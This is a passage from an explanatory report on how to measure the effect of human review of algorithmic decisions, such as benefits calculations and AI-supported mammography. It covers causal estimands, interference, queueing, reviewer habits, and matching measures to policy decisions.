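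By Deng and colleagues' rule of thumb, the variance should fall by a factor of one over the triggered share, which is four here. In the invented trial it only halves, because the flagged claims contain most of the errors and so most of the variation. Halving the variance is still about as useful as doubling the size of the trial. But the multiplication assumes that review had no effect on the unflagged claims.

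### When staff choose the claims

Now suppose there are no flags. Caseworkers in the review arm read down a list and open the 2,500 claims that worry them, and the errors are the same as before. Nobody reads the list in the automated-only arm, so nobody knows which 2,500 claims caseworkers would have opened there.

Dropping the unopened claims from the review arm and comparing the rest with the whole automated-only arm makes review look harmful by 4 percentage points (12 percent against 8 percent). *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome were used to informatively address noncompliance*, a paper on a surgical trial, explains that excluding patients who did not follow their assigned treatment biases the results when something unrecorded affects both compliance and outcome. Here, that factor is whatever made a caseworker suspicious.

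If a panel supplies the correct amounts, the agency can still use its log to measure the effect of review on errors. Of the opened claims, 500 had wrong amounts before review and 300 had wrong amounts after it. The agency can't measure the effect on rent arrears from the log, so it needs another method for that.

That method uses the lottery as an instrumental variable. Walker and colleagues list three conditions for an instrument: it must be associated with receiving the treatment, share no uncontrolled cause with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the treatment (the exclusion restriction). The lottery meets the first condition because caseworkers open claims only in the review arm, and it meets the second by design.

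Let R = 1 for a claim that a caseworker would open if it were in the review arm, and R = 0 otherwise. Every claim in both arms has a value of R, but the agency can see it only in the review arm.

1. The total effect is a weighted average. It equals the share of claims with R = 1 times the average effect on those claims, plus the share with R = 0 times the average effect on those.
2. Assume that assignment changes nothing for claims that nobody would open. The part for R = 0 is then zero.
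3. Because of the lottery, the share of claims with R = 1 is the same in both arms, apart from chance. In the review arm it is 25 percent.
4. Dividing the total effect by this share gives the effect on the claims that caseworkers open.

In symbols,

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] ÷ Pr(R = 1),

or 2.0 ÷ 0.25 = 8 points. This matches the log, even though the analyst never learned which claims in the automated-only arm caseworkers would have opened. The interval is wider than for the flagged claims, at roughly 5 to 11 points instead of 6 to 10, because the noise from the unopened claims is still in the numerator.

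The 8-point reduction in errors applies only to claims that caseworkers choose to open. Walker and colleagues call this a complier or local average treatment effect, meaning the effect on those whose treatment the instrument changed. Review cannot also cut errors by 8 points among the other 7,500 claims, because that would remove 600 errors from a group that has only 300.

### How delay breaks the estimate

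The assumption that assignment changes nothing for unopened claims is doubtful whenever review takes time. If caseworkers must read the list before the agency pays anyone, every claim in the review arm waits, including the 7,500 that nobody opens.

Suppose the outcome is whether a claimant lacks a correct payment at day 30, and 150 correct payments on unopened claims go out late. For simplicity, suppose also that all payments on opened claims arrive on time. The review arm then has 600 people with wrong amounts and 150 with late payments, or 7.5 percent, against 8.0 percent in the automated-only arm. The difference of 0.5 points is the correct total benefit of the policy. Dividing it by 0.25, the share of claims opened, gives a benefit of 2 points per opened claim, but caseworkers actually produced a benefit of 8 points per opened claim.

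The calculation is wrong because it attributes the effect of waiting on 7,500 people to the 2,500 claims that caseworkers opened. The error equals the effect on unopened claims times their share, divided by the share that caseworkers opened, here 2.0 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 6 points. With 250 late payments, the same method would suggest that opening a claim harms the claimant. A given effect on unopened claims causes a larger error when a policy reviews fewer cases. If caseworkers opened 5 percent of claims, a harm of 1 point to each of the others would shift the estimate by 19 points.

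Assignment can also affect outcomes directly in ways other than delay. Walker and colleagues mention participants who know they are in the control group and seek the treatment elsewhere. Similarly, a claimant in the automated-only arm who hears that other people get a caseworker may phone the office and ask for one. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that inviting users to try a feature can have side effects unrelated to the feature, which they leave out of their analysis because they want to learn about the feature itself. A benefits agency can't leave out a month's wait.

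An agency could test the assumption with a comparison that Deng and colleagues use mainly to make their estimates more precise. An analyst uses the review arm to learn which kinds of claims caseworkers tend to leave unopened, then gives those kinds more weight in the automated-only arm so that the weighted group resembles the unopened claims. If assignment changed nothing for unopened claims, the two groups' outcomes should match. A mismatch could mean that assignment did affect those claims, or that caseworkers chose which claims to open for reasons the records don't contain.

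A better solution is to have caseworkers choose before the lottery. They would read the list for all 20,000 claims and mark about 5,000, and the agency would then randomize. The mark would work like the algorithm's flag. This takes twice as much sorting. The agency would also pay the algorithm's amount on about 2,500 claims that had worried its own staff, and about 500 of those amounts would be wrong. Claims in both arms would wait for the sorting, so the trial would no longer measure the harm from that wait.

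### Approval without reading

A log may also include approvals of files that nobody read, much like the one-click rejections that the ICO described in recruitment. In the variant with flags, for example, caseworkers might have approved 500 of the 2,500 flagged claims without opening them. If those 500 claims contained 100 errors, all 100 would have remained. The other 2,000 claims would then have contained 400 errors, of which caseworkers would have caught 300 while introducing 100 new ones.

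The four numbers in the first table stay the same. But caseworkers caught 75 percent of the errors in the files they read, and reading a file reduced errors by 10 points, not 8. The 60 percent figure is therefore partly due to files they didn't read, not only to poor judgement.

In a clinical trial, approval without reading would count as non-adherence, which *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* defines as a participant's failure to fully receive the assigned condition. Patients often cause non-adherence themselves by not taking their pills. Here the reviewer causes it, like a nurse who signs the chart without giving the drug, and the claimant probably never finds out.

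The total effect of 2.0 points already accounts for the unread files. An analyst who knows that caseworkers read 20 percent of claims could divide 2.0 by 0.20 to estimate that reading has an effect of 10 points. This works for errors, because a claim that a caseworker approves unread keeps the algorithm's amount. It fails for payment by day 30 or rent arrears, because the unread claim still waited in the queue. The claimant may also have received a letter saying that a person had confirmed the amount, which may discourage an appeal.

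Caseworkers may also skim a file, or read all of it and still defer to the algorithm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In some studies, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and wrong advice misled even those trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. These doctors looked at the cases, but in an agency's log their approvals of wrong decisions would look the same as approvals by someone who never opened the file. Telling staff to open every file would help only with the unopened ones.

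### Mammography screening in Sweden

A large trial of breast screening randomized a policy in which an AI risk score determined how much human review each case received. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Under the alternative described in the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The researchers expected about a tenth of mammograms to score 10. The radiologists saw the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. By default, they were to recall the women in the top 1 percent of risk, except for obvious false alarms.

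The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, before the next scheduled round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. The table's counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's statement on the final results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

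| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that interval cancers would be no more than 20 percent more frequent under the new policy. The rate under the new policy was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that goal while radiologists did 44.2 percent fewer readings. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University nevertheless promised fewer missed cancers in the headline of its statement, which overstates the finding.

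Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was significantly higher in the AI group (p = 0.031). The figures in the table match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which is 338 ÷ 420 in the AI group and 262 ÷ 355 in the other. Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors knew of 65 more cancers in the AI group. Some of this difference may be chance. The other group probably has counterparts to some of the extra cancers that later screening will find, and others might never have caused any harm. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial therefore judged the radiologists against a count of known cancers that depended partly on the screening policy.

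All these differences are effects per woman assigned. Dividing them by the share of mammograms that two radiologists read does not give an effect per second reading, because assignment also changed how radiologists read every mammogram in the AI group. They saw scores and marks on all of them, so the exclusion restriction fails.

Researchers could learn more by running the AI on the stored images from the group screened without it, since the score depends only on the image. They could then compare two radiologists with AI against two without it among women with a score of 10, which isolates how much the scores and marks help, and one radiologist with AI against two without it among women with lower scores. The registry entry describes AI scoring only for the AI group.

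The trial also can't show what would happen without radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram in both groups. The number of readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.2, and the effect of going from two readers to one is weak evidence about the effect of going from one to none. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, similarly describes the AI as a tool for triage and support, not a substitute for the radiologist. He adds that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with radiologists of moderate to high experience.

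The trial also does not count the AI errors that radiologists caught. For most women the AI produced a score rather than a decision, so radiologists had no algorithmic decision to overturn. The closest thing to a decision was the default recall of the top 1 percent. A radiologist who dismissed such a recall as an obvious false alarm was overriding the AI, but the outcomes in the registry entry do not include a count of these dismissals. Even with that count, selective labels would make it hard to tell how many dismissals were right, because women who are not recalled have no further tests.

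## How workload and reviewer habits change the effect

In the invented benefits trial, caseworkers review 10,000 of the 20,000 claims. If the agency adopts the policy, they will have to review all 20,000, and similar numbers every year after that. The agency wants to know how claimants would fare if caseworkers reviewed every claim, compared with none. The trial instead compares reviewed and unreviewed claims in the same office during the same few months, when caseworkers have half as many claims to review as they would after adoption.

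The fraction of all cases that an organisation sends to human review is the reviewed share. It is 50 percent during this trial, 100 percent if the agency adopts the policy and 0 percent if it drops it. Let Y(1; s) be a claim's outcome if it goes to the review arm when the reviewed share is s, and Y(0; s) its outcome in the automated-only arm at the same share. On average,

Y(1; 100%) − Y(0; 0%) = [Y(1; 50%) − Y(0; 50%)] + [Y(1; 100%) − Y(1; 50%)] + [Y(0; 50%) − Y(0; 0%)].

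The left side is the effect the policy-maker wants to know, and the first bracket on the right is the effect the trial estimates. The second bracket is the change in a reviewed claim's outcome when the caseworkers' load doubles, and the third is the change in an unreviewed claim's outcome when the office starts reviewing other people's claims. Without interference, both changes would be zero and the trial would estimate the effect the policy-maker wants to know. A trial with a single reviewed share can't estimate either change, however many claims it includes.

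### Queues

Delays grow slowly with workload at first and then very quickly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to study offices where an AI system drafts work and people check it. They treat the reviewing team as a single server that handles one task at a time, and they assume that tasks arrive at random moments. The average wait before someone starts on a task is then

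wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task.

Here ρ is the fraction of time the team is busy. The term c² measures how much the time per task varies, and equals the variance divided by the square of the average.

In an invented office, 10 claims arrive per hour and one caseworker spends an average of 12 minutes on each claim she reviews, so she can review at most five per hour. With c² = 1, the wait depends on the share of claims she reviews as follows.

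| Reviewed share | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 40% | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 45% | 90% | 108 minutes |
| 50% or more | 100% | grows without limit |

A trial that sends a quarter of the claims to review would find almost no delay. If the office then reviewed every claim at the same pace, the backlog would grow by about five claims an hour, or 200 in a 40-hour week.

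The variability term matters because some work comes back. In the model, a reviewer misses some errors, which return later to the same team as complaints or corrections. Bartolucci and Vivo give the example of a task that takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on it, but 15 percent of tasks come back and need, on average, more than two further hours. The average falls to 51 minutes, but the few long cases make the time per task much less predictable. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. AI shortens the wait only when the team would be busy more than about 76 percent of the time without it.

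The model describes a switch from manual work to checking AI drafts, whereas the benefits agency adds human review to an algorithm that already makes the decisions. But as in the model, missed errors can come back to the agency's staff, here as appeals. Appeals take weeks to arrive, so a short trial may end before the extra work reaches staff.

### Less time per file

The caseworker with 10 claims an hour cannot spend 12 minutes on each, so an office that reviews everything must hire more people or shorten the reviews. How much a shorter review costs depends on how quickly a reviewer finds errors. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the share of cases still wrong after r minutes of review is

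p(r) = p_inf + (p_0 − p_inf)e^(−kr).

In this formula, p_0 is the error rate with no review, p_inf is the rate that would remain after unlimited review, and k measures the reviewer's skill at checking. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before. This shape is plausible, since people find glaring mistakes before subtle ones, but it was assumed rather than estimated from data.

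Suppose that p_0 = 8 percent, p_inf = 2 percent and k = 0.2 per minute, and that caseworkers introduce no errors of their own. Then

- 12 minutes per claim leaves 2 + 6e^(−2.4) = 2.5 percent of claims wrong;
- 3 minutes per claim leaves 2 + 6e^(−0.6) = 5.3 percent wrong.

Suppose the office runs a trial in which a quarter of its claims are assigned to review and reviewers have 12 minutes for each. The error rate is 2.5 percent in the review arm and 8 percent in the automated-only arm, a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. The office then extends review to every claim with the same staff, who now have 3 minutes per claim. The reduction falls to 2.7 points, about half of the trial estimate.

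The trial estimated the effect of 12-minute reviews correctly, but the office then adopted a different review policy. An agency can easily make such a change without noticing because the written instructions to caseworkers stay the same.

The 3-minute policy may be a reasonable choice. It takes the same number of caseworker hours as 12-minute reviews of a quarter of the claims, and removes about twice as many errors across the office (2.7 points against 1.4). But part of the time it saves per claim will be lost to later work on the errors it misses. If every remaining error leads to an appeal that takes a caseworker four hours, cutting a review from 12 minutes to 3 saves 9 minutes and adds an average of 6.6 minutes of appeals work. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an organisation will underestimate this extra work if it falls on people whose time the organisation doesn't measure, such as customers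 or another department.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

In the last example, a manager cut the time per file. Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers who set their own pace would do the same. In their model, a reviewer glances at a case and forms a view of the probability π that it contains an error. She then chooses how many minutes r to spend on it, so as to minimise

θr + Kπe^(−kr).

The first term is the cost of her time, where θ is the cost of making everyone else in the queue wait for one more minute of review. The second is the expected cost of missing the error, where K is the loss from an error that gets through. (This version ignores errors that no amount of review would find.) She should check the case only if π is greater than

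π* = θ/(kK),

and should then spend (1/k) × ln(kKπ/θ) minutes on it. A longer queue raises θ, which raises the threshold and also shortens the reviews of cases above it.

In this invented example, k = 0.2 per minute, a missed error is as bad as losing 250 minutes of a caseworker's time, and θ is 1 on a quiet day and 5 on a busy day.

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for checking | 2% risk | 10% risk |
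| Time on a claim with 8% risk | 7 minutes | none |
| Time on a claim with 40% risk | 15 minutes | 7 minutes |

On the busy day, the caseworker approves the 8 percent claim without reading it. In the model, this is the best use of the caseworker's time, though a manager who looked at the log might call it careless.

Hard cases make this worse because they need more attention and lengthen the queue. In a numerical example by Bartolucci and Vivo, risky drafts become more common while the number of drafts stays the same. The average wait more than doubles, and the risk threshold for checking a draft rises from 11 to 33 percent. Reviewers therefore pass more drafts unchecked even though more of them are wrong.

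The result comes from theory, and real reviewers may not weigh accuracy against delay this way. Some will check every file carefully while the queue grows, which protects accuracy but lengthens delays. Bartolucci and Vivo also acknowledge that the threshold need not always rise with the load, because spending less time on each case shortens the queue. A trial run in a quiet period may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of review in a busy one, even with the same staff and instructions.

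### Staff taken from other work

Reviewing a larger share of claims can also harm the claims that nobody reviews, if it takes staff away from them. At day 90 in the claims trial, 500 people in the automated-only arm and 360 in the review arm lacked a correct payment, so the share of people without one was 1.4 percentage points lower in the review arm.

Now suppose the agency staffed the review by moving people from the appeals team. With fewer staff, appeals correct only 150 errors in the automated-only arm by day 90 instead of 300, so 650 people there lack a correct payment. For simplicity, the review arm stays at 360. The trial's estimated gain is then (650 − 360) ÷ 10,000 = 2.9 points. Without review, though, the appeals team would have kept its staff and 500 people would have lacked a correct payment, so the policy's gain is still 1.4 points. The other 1.5 points are harm the trial did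 to its comparison group, which appears in the results as a benefit of review.

In practice, claimants in the review arm would appeal to the same depleted team. Suppose the number of appeals the team completes falls in proportion to the share of cases reviewed, so reviewing 50 percent halves it and reviewing 100 percent leaves nobody to handle appeals before day 90. Caseworkers leave 540 wrong amounts in the review arm, of which appeals would normally correct 180. The table shows how many people per 10,000 would lack a correct payment at day 90.

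| Reviewed share | Reviewed claims | Unreviewed claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 500 |
| 50% (the trial) | 450 | 650 |
| 100% | 540 | none |

The trial compares the two numbers in the middle row and finds a gain of 2.0 points. The agency needs to compare 540 with 500, which shows that reviewing every claim would make results worse by 0.4 points. The trial's estimate therefore has the wrong sign for the agency's decision, even though random assignment worked perfectly.

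The agency could have detected this problem by comparing how many errors appeals corrected in the automated-only arm with how many they normally corrected in earlier years. A sudden fall suggests that the trial is affecting that arm. The agency could also hire extra reviewers for the trial and leave the appeals team unchanged. It would then have to keep paying those reviewers after adoption, or the trial would again have tested a policy that the agency did not adopt.

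### Habits that depend on the trial

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may work differently once she has seen enough cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, study this for judges who receive an algorithm's advice, as in the Dane County bail trial. When the advice differs from what a judge would have done without it, the judge follows it with some probability. Other studies usually treat this probability as fixed for each judge, but Raji and Liu let it depend on the judge's earlier cases in one of three ways.

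- **Exposure.** Judges follow the advice more often if a larger share of their past cases came with it. Someone who sees a score on every case builds it into a routine, while someone who sees it occasionally may ignore it for the sake of consistency.
- **Capacity.** Judges follow the advice less often if they have seen many high-risk warnings, because they can respond to only so many.
- **Trust.** Judges follow the advice less often if they have seen it turn out to be wrong.

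In all three models, showing a judge the advice in one case affects that judge's decisions in later cases. This is interference, even though there is no staff shortage and the cases share only the judge.

Raji and Liu compare two ways of running a trial with two identical judges. In one, a lottery with even odds decides in each case whether the judge gets the advice. In the other, one judge always gets the advice and the other never does. As an invented example, suppose that always following the advice would raise the detention rate by 10 points, and that a judge follows it with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × (share of past cases with advice). When each judge gets the advice half of the time, the probability settles at 0.5 and the estimated effect is 5 points. When one judge always gets it, that judge's probability is 0.7 and the estimated effect is 7 points, which is what a court would see if it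 adopted the tool.

In the capacity model, the lottery among cases overstates the effect of adoption instead of understating it. Suppose half of all cases carry a high-risk warning and the probability is 0.3 − 0.4 × (share of past cases in which the judge saw such a warning). The lottery then gives an effect of 2 points, while full use of the tool gives 1. We cannot tell from the trial's results which habit the judges have, or whether the lottery's estimate is too high or too low.

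Raji and Liu also ran simulations with the Dane County data. Their simulated judges start from the real judge's decisions and respond to advice according to one of the models. In the exposure model, changing which judge received the advice changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Lowering the threshold for a high-risk warning produced more warnings and a smaller measured effect, and so did making the advice less accurate.

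These simulations are weak evidence about real judges because the habits in them were assumed. The tenfold change also occurred in one of the smallest groups, which had 154 people in the preliminary data. Raji and Liu say the simulations illustrate their model and are not a basis for statistical conclusions. Still, the simulations show that habits of a plausible size could change a trial's estimate considerably.

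The Dane County judge decided the cases in both groups, so the judge's habits could affect both. In the benefits trial, caseworkers review no claims in the automated-only arm, so their habits can change outcomes only in the review arm. Every claim they review comes with the algorithm's decision, whatever share of claims is reviewed. But a higher share gives each caseworker more claims per week, so habits that come with repetition will form sooner.

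### Four effects of repeated exposure

A trial could measure habits directly instead of assuming them. For this purpose, Wang and Baiocchi define four effects of algorithmic advice on the people who receive it, each at a time t after the trial starts. The global effect compares constant advice with no advice, and the immediate effect compares first-time advice at t with no advice. The habituation effect compares constant advice with first-time advice at t. The skilling effect compares people who had the advice until t and then lost it with people who never had it.

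The same ideas apply to review, with the algorithm alone as the baseline instead of the person without advice. In a hypothetical agency, the algorithm gets 8.0 percent of amounts wrong in month six. Caseworkers who start reviewing that month reduce this to 5.0 percent. Colleagues who have reviewed claims since month one have become used to agreeing with the algorithm, and 6.2 percent of the amounts on their claims are still wrong.

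| Effect in month six | Comparison | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | new reviewers (5.0%) with the algorithm alone (8.0%) | 3.0 points fewer |
| Habituation | experienced reviewers (6.2%) with new reviewers (5.0%) | 1.2 points more |
| Global | experienced reviewers (6.2%) with the algorithm alone (8.0%) | 1.8 points fewer |
| Skilling | experienced reviewers working unaided (7.0%) with caseworkers who have never reviewed (6.0%) | 1.0 point more |

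The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here −3.0 + 1.2 = −1.8. An agency that ran its trial for one week would measure something close to the immediate effect, so it would expect to avoid far more errors than it does by month six. Alibaba's trial of a supervised chatbot lasted 17 days, which is short for studying habits.

The skilling effect needs some adjustment. If the agency ends review, the algorithm decides every claim alone, so the caseworkers' past work makes no difference. Their skills matter again only if they have to decide claims themselves, for example when the algorithm breaks down. The last row of the table therefore compares caseworkers deciding claims without the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence that people lose skills by working with AI as still early.

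The signs of the effects also help in deciding what to do. If review works well at first and then fades, as in the table, reviewers may be approving too readily or may have stopped paying attention. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, because the effect estimates don't distinguish between these causes. Regular retraining is one possible remedy. If review does harm at first and improves later, reviewers need practice before they work on real cases.

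The effect of review can also change for reasons unrelated to reviewers' habits. Suppose new reviewers cut errors by 3.4 points in month one but by only 3.0 points in month six, because the claims had become harder to check. Experienced reviewers in month six cut errors by 1.8 points. Harder claims then account for 0.4 points of the 1.6-point fall since month one, and habituation accounts for the other 1.2. Without new reviewers in month six, the agency could not separate the two.

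### What it costs to measure habits

To get those new reviewers, an agency has to randomize caseworkers as well as claims. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people have the advice throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop at randomly chosen times. With six monthly periods, the design needs at least 12 people to put one in each group, and many more for a precise answer.

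They also work out how far a lottery among individual decisions misses the global effect. In one of their examples, people who have had constant advice are β more likely to follow it than people who are seeing it for the first time. Over a long trial, the estimate then falls short of the global effect by

(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of decisions that come with advice and μ is the algorithm's accuracy. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.92 and β = 0.2, the trial understates the improvement in accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. If only a tenth of decisions come with advice, it does so by 15.1 points. A trial that starts cautiously, with advice on only a few cases, would therefore be the least informative about what happens when everyone has it. The formula applies to people who also make decisions without advice, so a caseworker who does nothing but review would not produce this particular error.

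Randomizing decisions can still be the better choice for a small organisation. Randomizing decision-makers removes the bias but gives a noisier estimate, because people differ and there are far fewer of them than decisions. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, the design with staggered starts and stops had the smaller overall error only with about 175 or more decision-makers when β was 0.2, and about 833 or more when it was 0.1. Half of the trials in their survey had 89 or fewer decision-makers. An office with 40 caseworkers might learn more about the average effect by randomizing decisions, despite the bias, though it would learn little about habits.

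The survey covered 274 trials published between 2023 and mid-2026. Its finding that only 51 dealt with changing behaviour is approximate, because an AI research tool did the first reading and a researcher who checked its answers changed this entry in 36 cases. About three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used written scenarios, where people may not work long enough to form the habits of a real job.

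### Looking for spillover in Dane County

Imai and colleagues assume there is no interference between cases, meaning that showing the judge a printout in one case does not affect the decision in another. To test this, they grouped the 1,891 cases by hearing date, which gave 274 dates, and checked whether the judge decided differently after a day on which more cases had come with printouts. They compared the pattern in the data with the patterns that would appear if they redrew the earlier assignments at random. The p-value was 0.71, so they found no sign that earlier printouts affected later decisions.

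This is the best direct evidence against interference in any of these trials, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Imai and colleagues ran the test on simulated data with spillover of different sizes. It detected spillover about 80 percent of the time only when the odds of a harsher decision were about 2.7 times as high after a day when all cases had printouts as after a day when none did, so they advise caution in interpreting the result. They also could not look for effects from one hearing to the next, because they didn't know the order of cases within a day.

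Raji and Liu raise a more fundamental objection. The test shuffles which earlier cases had printouts but leaves the overall share at about half. If a judge's habits depend on that share, they settle after enough cases and affect every later decision equally, so the test cannot detect them. To detect them, the court would have needed another judge, or another period, with a different share of printouts.

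The objection shows only that the habit could exist. The test makes large day-to-day spillover unlikely for this one judge, but it does not establish how the judge would have behaved with a printout in every case.

Economists deal with this problem by randomizing the share of people treated. Raji and Liu give the example of trials that offer help to some job-seekers. Researchers randomly assign a share to each labour market, such as a quarter of job-seekers in one town and three-quarters in another, and then choose the individuals at random. A benefits agency with 30 offices could do the same by randomly assigning each office to have 0, 50 or 100 percent of its claims reviewed. Comparing the offices at 0 and 100 percent would estimate the effect the policy-maker wants to know, including the effects of queues, appeals and habits. But the estimate's precision would depend mostly on the number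 of offices, which is only 30, rather than on the many thousands of claims.

### The capture rate has the same weakness

An agency that reports the capture rate avoids one of the problems above, because that rate doesn't depend on the automated-only arm. When review took staff from appeals, the automated-only arm did worse and the estimated effect doubled, but caseworkers still caught 480 of 800 errors.

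Anything that changes how caseworkers review claims, however, directly changes the capture rate. In the office with 10 claims an hour, 12-minute reviews reduce errors from 8.0 to 2.5 percent, a capture rate of 68 percent. When the office extends review to every claim and cuts the time to 3 minutes, the capture rate falls by half, to 34 percent. The total effect also falls by half, because in this example review affects errors only through what caseworkers catch.

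Habits also reduce the effect. If the caseworkers in the table of four effects introduce no errors, the new ones catch 3.0 of every 8.0 errors (38 percent) and the experienced ones catch 1.8 (23 percent). A catch rate from the agency's first-week log would be accurate for that week but far too high by month six. Caseworkers could also improve with experience, in which case the early rate would be too low.

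How the agency presents the result can affect whether review catches more or fewer errors at full scale. If it tells caseworkers that they catch most errors, the algorithm's designers may rely on them more. Caseworkers who hear that the algorithm is usually right may check less. A trial that ended before anyone announced the figures would not measure either effect.

The capture rate is easier to monitor after adoption than the total effect, because the agency can ask its panel to recheck a random sample of claims every few months. To keep measuring the total effect, the agency would have to leave a small random group of claims out of review, since otherwise there would be no automated-only arm to compare with.

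## Which decisions each measure can inform

Suppose the agency in the hypothetical benefits trial kept a full log. Review raised the share of claimants without a correct payment at day 30 by 0.4 percentage points, and caseworkers caught 60 percent of the algorithm's errors. Most of the decisions the agency now faces depend on only one of these figures.

### Keeping or ending review

The total effect is the right measure for deciding whether to end review, because it compares the present situation with one in which every claim goes to the algorithm alone. This holds provided the trial ran at the workload caseworkers would have after adoption. The capture rate would be 60 percent whether a review took a day or a month, and whether or not claimants would have won the same corrections on appeal.

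The agency still has to use judgement once it knows the total effect. Review led to 260 fewer wrong amounts but also 300 late payments, and which matters more depends on claimants' needs. The result was also uncertain, with an interval from slightly helpful to clearly harmful, so a manager who reads "no significant effect" as "no effect" and closes the team has misread the trial. The data cannot settle whether the agency should keep review unless it is shown to do harm, or end it unless it is shown to help.

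### Choosing which claims to send to people

Extending review to more claims is a separate decision from keeping it, because the added claims differ from those that caseworkers already see. When caseworkers reviewed only the 2,500 flagged claims, they caught 300 errors and introduced 100. When they reviewed all 10,000, they caught 480 and introduced 220. If they treated flagged claims the same way in both variants, reviewing the other 7,500 caught 180 errors and introduced 120. At 15 minutes per claim, as in the trial, reviewing those 7,500 takes 1,875 hours.

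| | Flagged claims (2,500) | Other claims (7,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught errors | 300 of 500 | 180 of 300 |
| Capture rate | 60% | 60% |
| Introduced errors | 100 | 120 |
| Net errors removed | 200 | 60 |
| Hours of review | 625 | 1,875 |
| Hours per error removed | 3 | 31 |

An hour spent on flagged claims removes ten times as many errors as an hour spent on the other group, but the capture rate is the same in both, so an agency can't use that rate to choose between them. The agency needs the effect within each kind of claim, which it can get by comparing flagged claims across the two arms.

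### Training, staffing and equipping reviewers

The total effect reflects both poor judgement and long queues, so the agency cannot use it to decide whether to spend on training or more staff. The agency needs the capture rate and the introduced-error rate, broken down by kind of error and time per file. It can estimate both from a panel's sample of ordinary claims or a set of planted errors.

An agency evaluating reviewer training needs both the capture rate and the introduced-error rate. Suppose a course teaches caseworkers to distrust the algorithm, and their capture rate rises from 60 to 70 percent while their introduced-error rate rises from 2.4 to 4 percent. They now catch 560 errors and introduce 368, for a net gain of 192 instead of 260. The course would have made the agency's decisions worse, but it would have looked like a success if the agency had measured only the capture rate.

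Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which training reduced but did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. He finds more promise in requiring reviewers to record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. An agency could test this by randomly assigning half of its caseworkers a screen that hides the algorithm's amount until they enter their own, then comparing all four cells of the error table between the two groups.

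### Repairing the algorithm

The engineers need a list of the algorithm's errors sorted by cause, including the errors that caseworkers missed. Suppose the algorithm makes 400 of its 800 errors by counting a duplicated payslip twice, and caseworkers catch 360 of these. It makes another 300 by treating four-weekly pay as monthly, and caseworkers catch only 60. The remaining 100 have assorted causes, and caseworkers catch 60.

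Which fault to repair first depends on whether review continues. If review stays, repairing the four-weekly fault prevents 240 wrong payments that would still get through, while repairing the payslip fault prevents only 40. This is true even though duplicated payslips appear six times as often as the four-weekly mistake in the override log. If review ends, repairing the payslip fault prevents more wrong payments (400 against 300).

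Repairs also change the effect of review. Once engineers repair the payslip fault, 400 errors remain, and caseworkers catch 120 of them. Their capture rate has halved to 30 percent, although they work exactly as before. They still replace 2.4 percent of correct amounts with wrong ones, now about 230 claims, so review causes a net increase of about 110 wrong amounts. If the engineers had repaired the four-weekly fault instead, the capture rate would have risen to 84 percent. Both of the agency's old figures are out of date after any large repair.

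### Matching measures to decisions

| Decision | Measure that answers it | Data it needs | Where the other measure misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or end review | Total effect, at the workload after adoption | Arm and outcome for every claim | The capture rate omits delay, cost and errors that appeals would fix |
| Send more or different claims to people | Total effect within each kind of claim, per hour of review | A flag set before the lottery, in both arms | Equal capture rates can hide very unequal benefits |
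| Train, staff and equip reviewers | Capture rate and introduced-error rate, by kind of error and time per file | The algorithm's decision, the final decision and ground truth for a sample that includes unchanged claims, or planted errors | The total effect mixes judgement with queues |
| Repair the algorithm | Errors by cause, caught and missed | The same sample, with the cause of each error | The total effect does not identify any fault |
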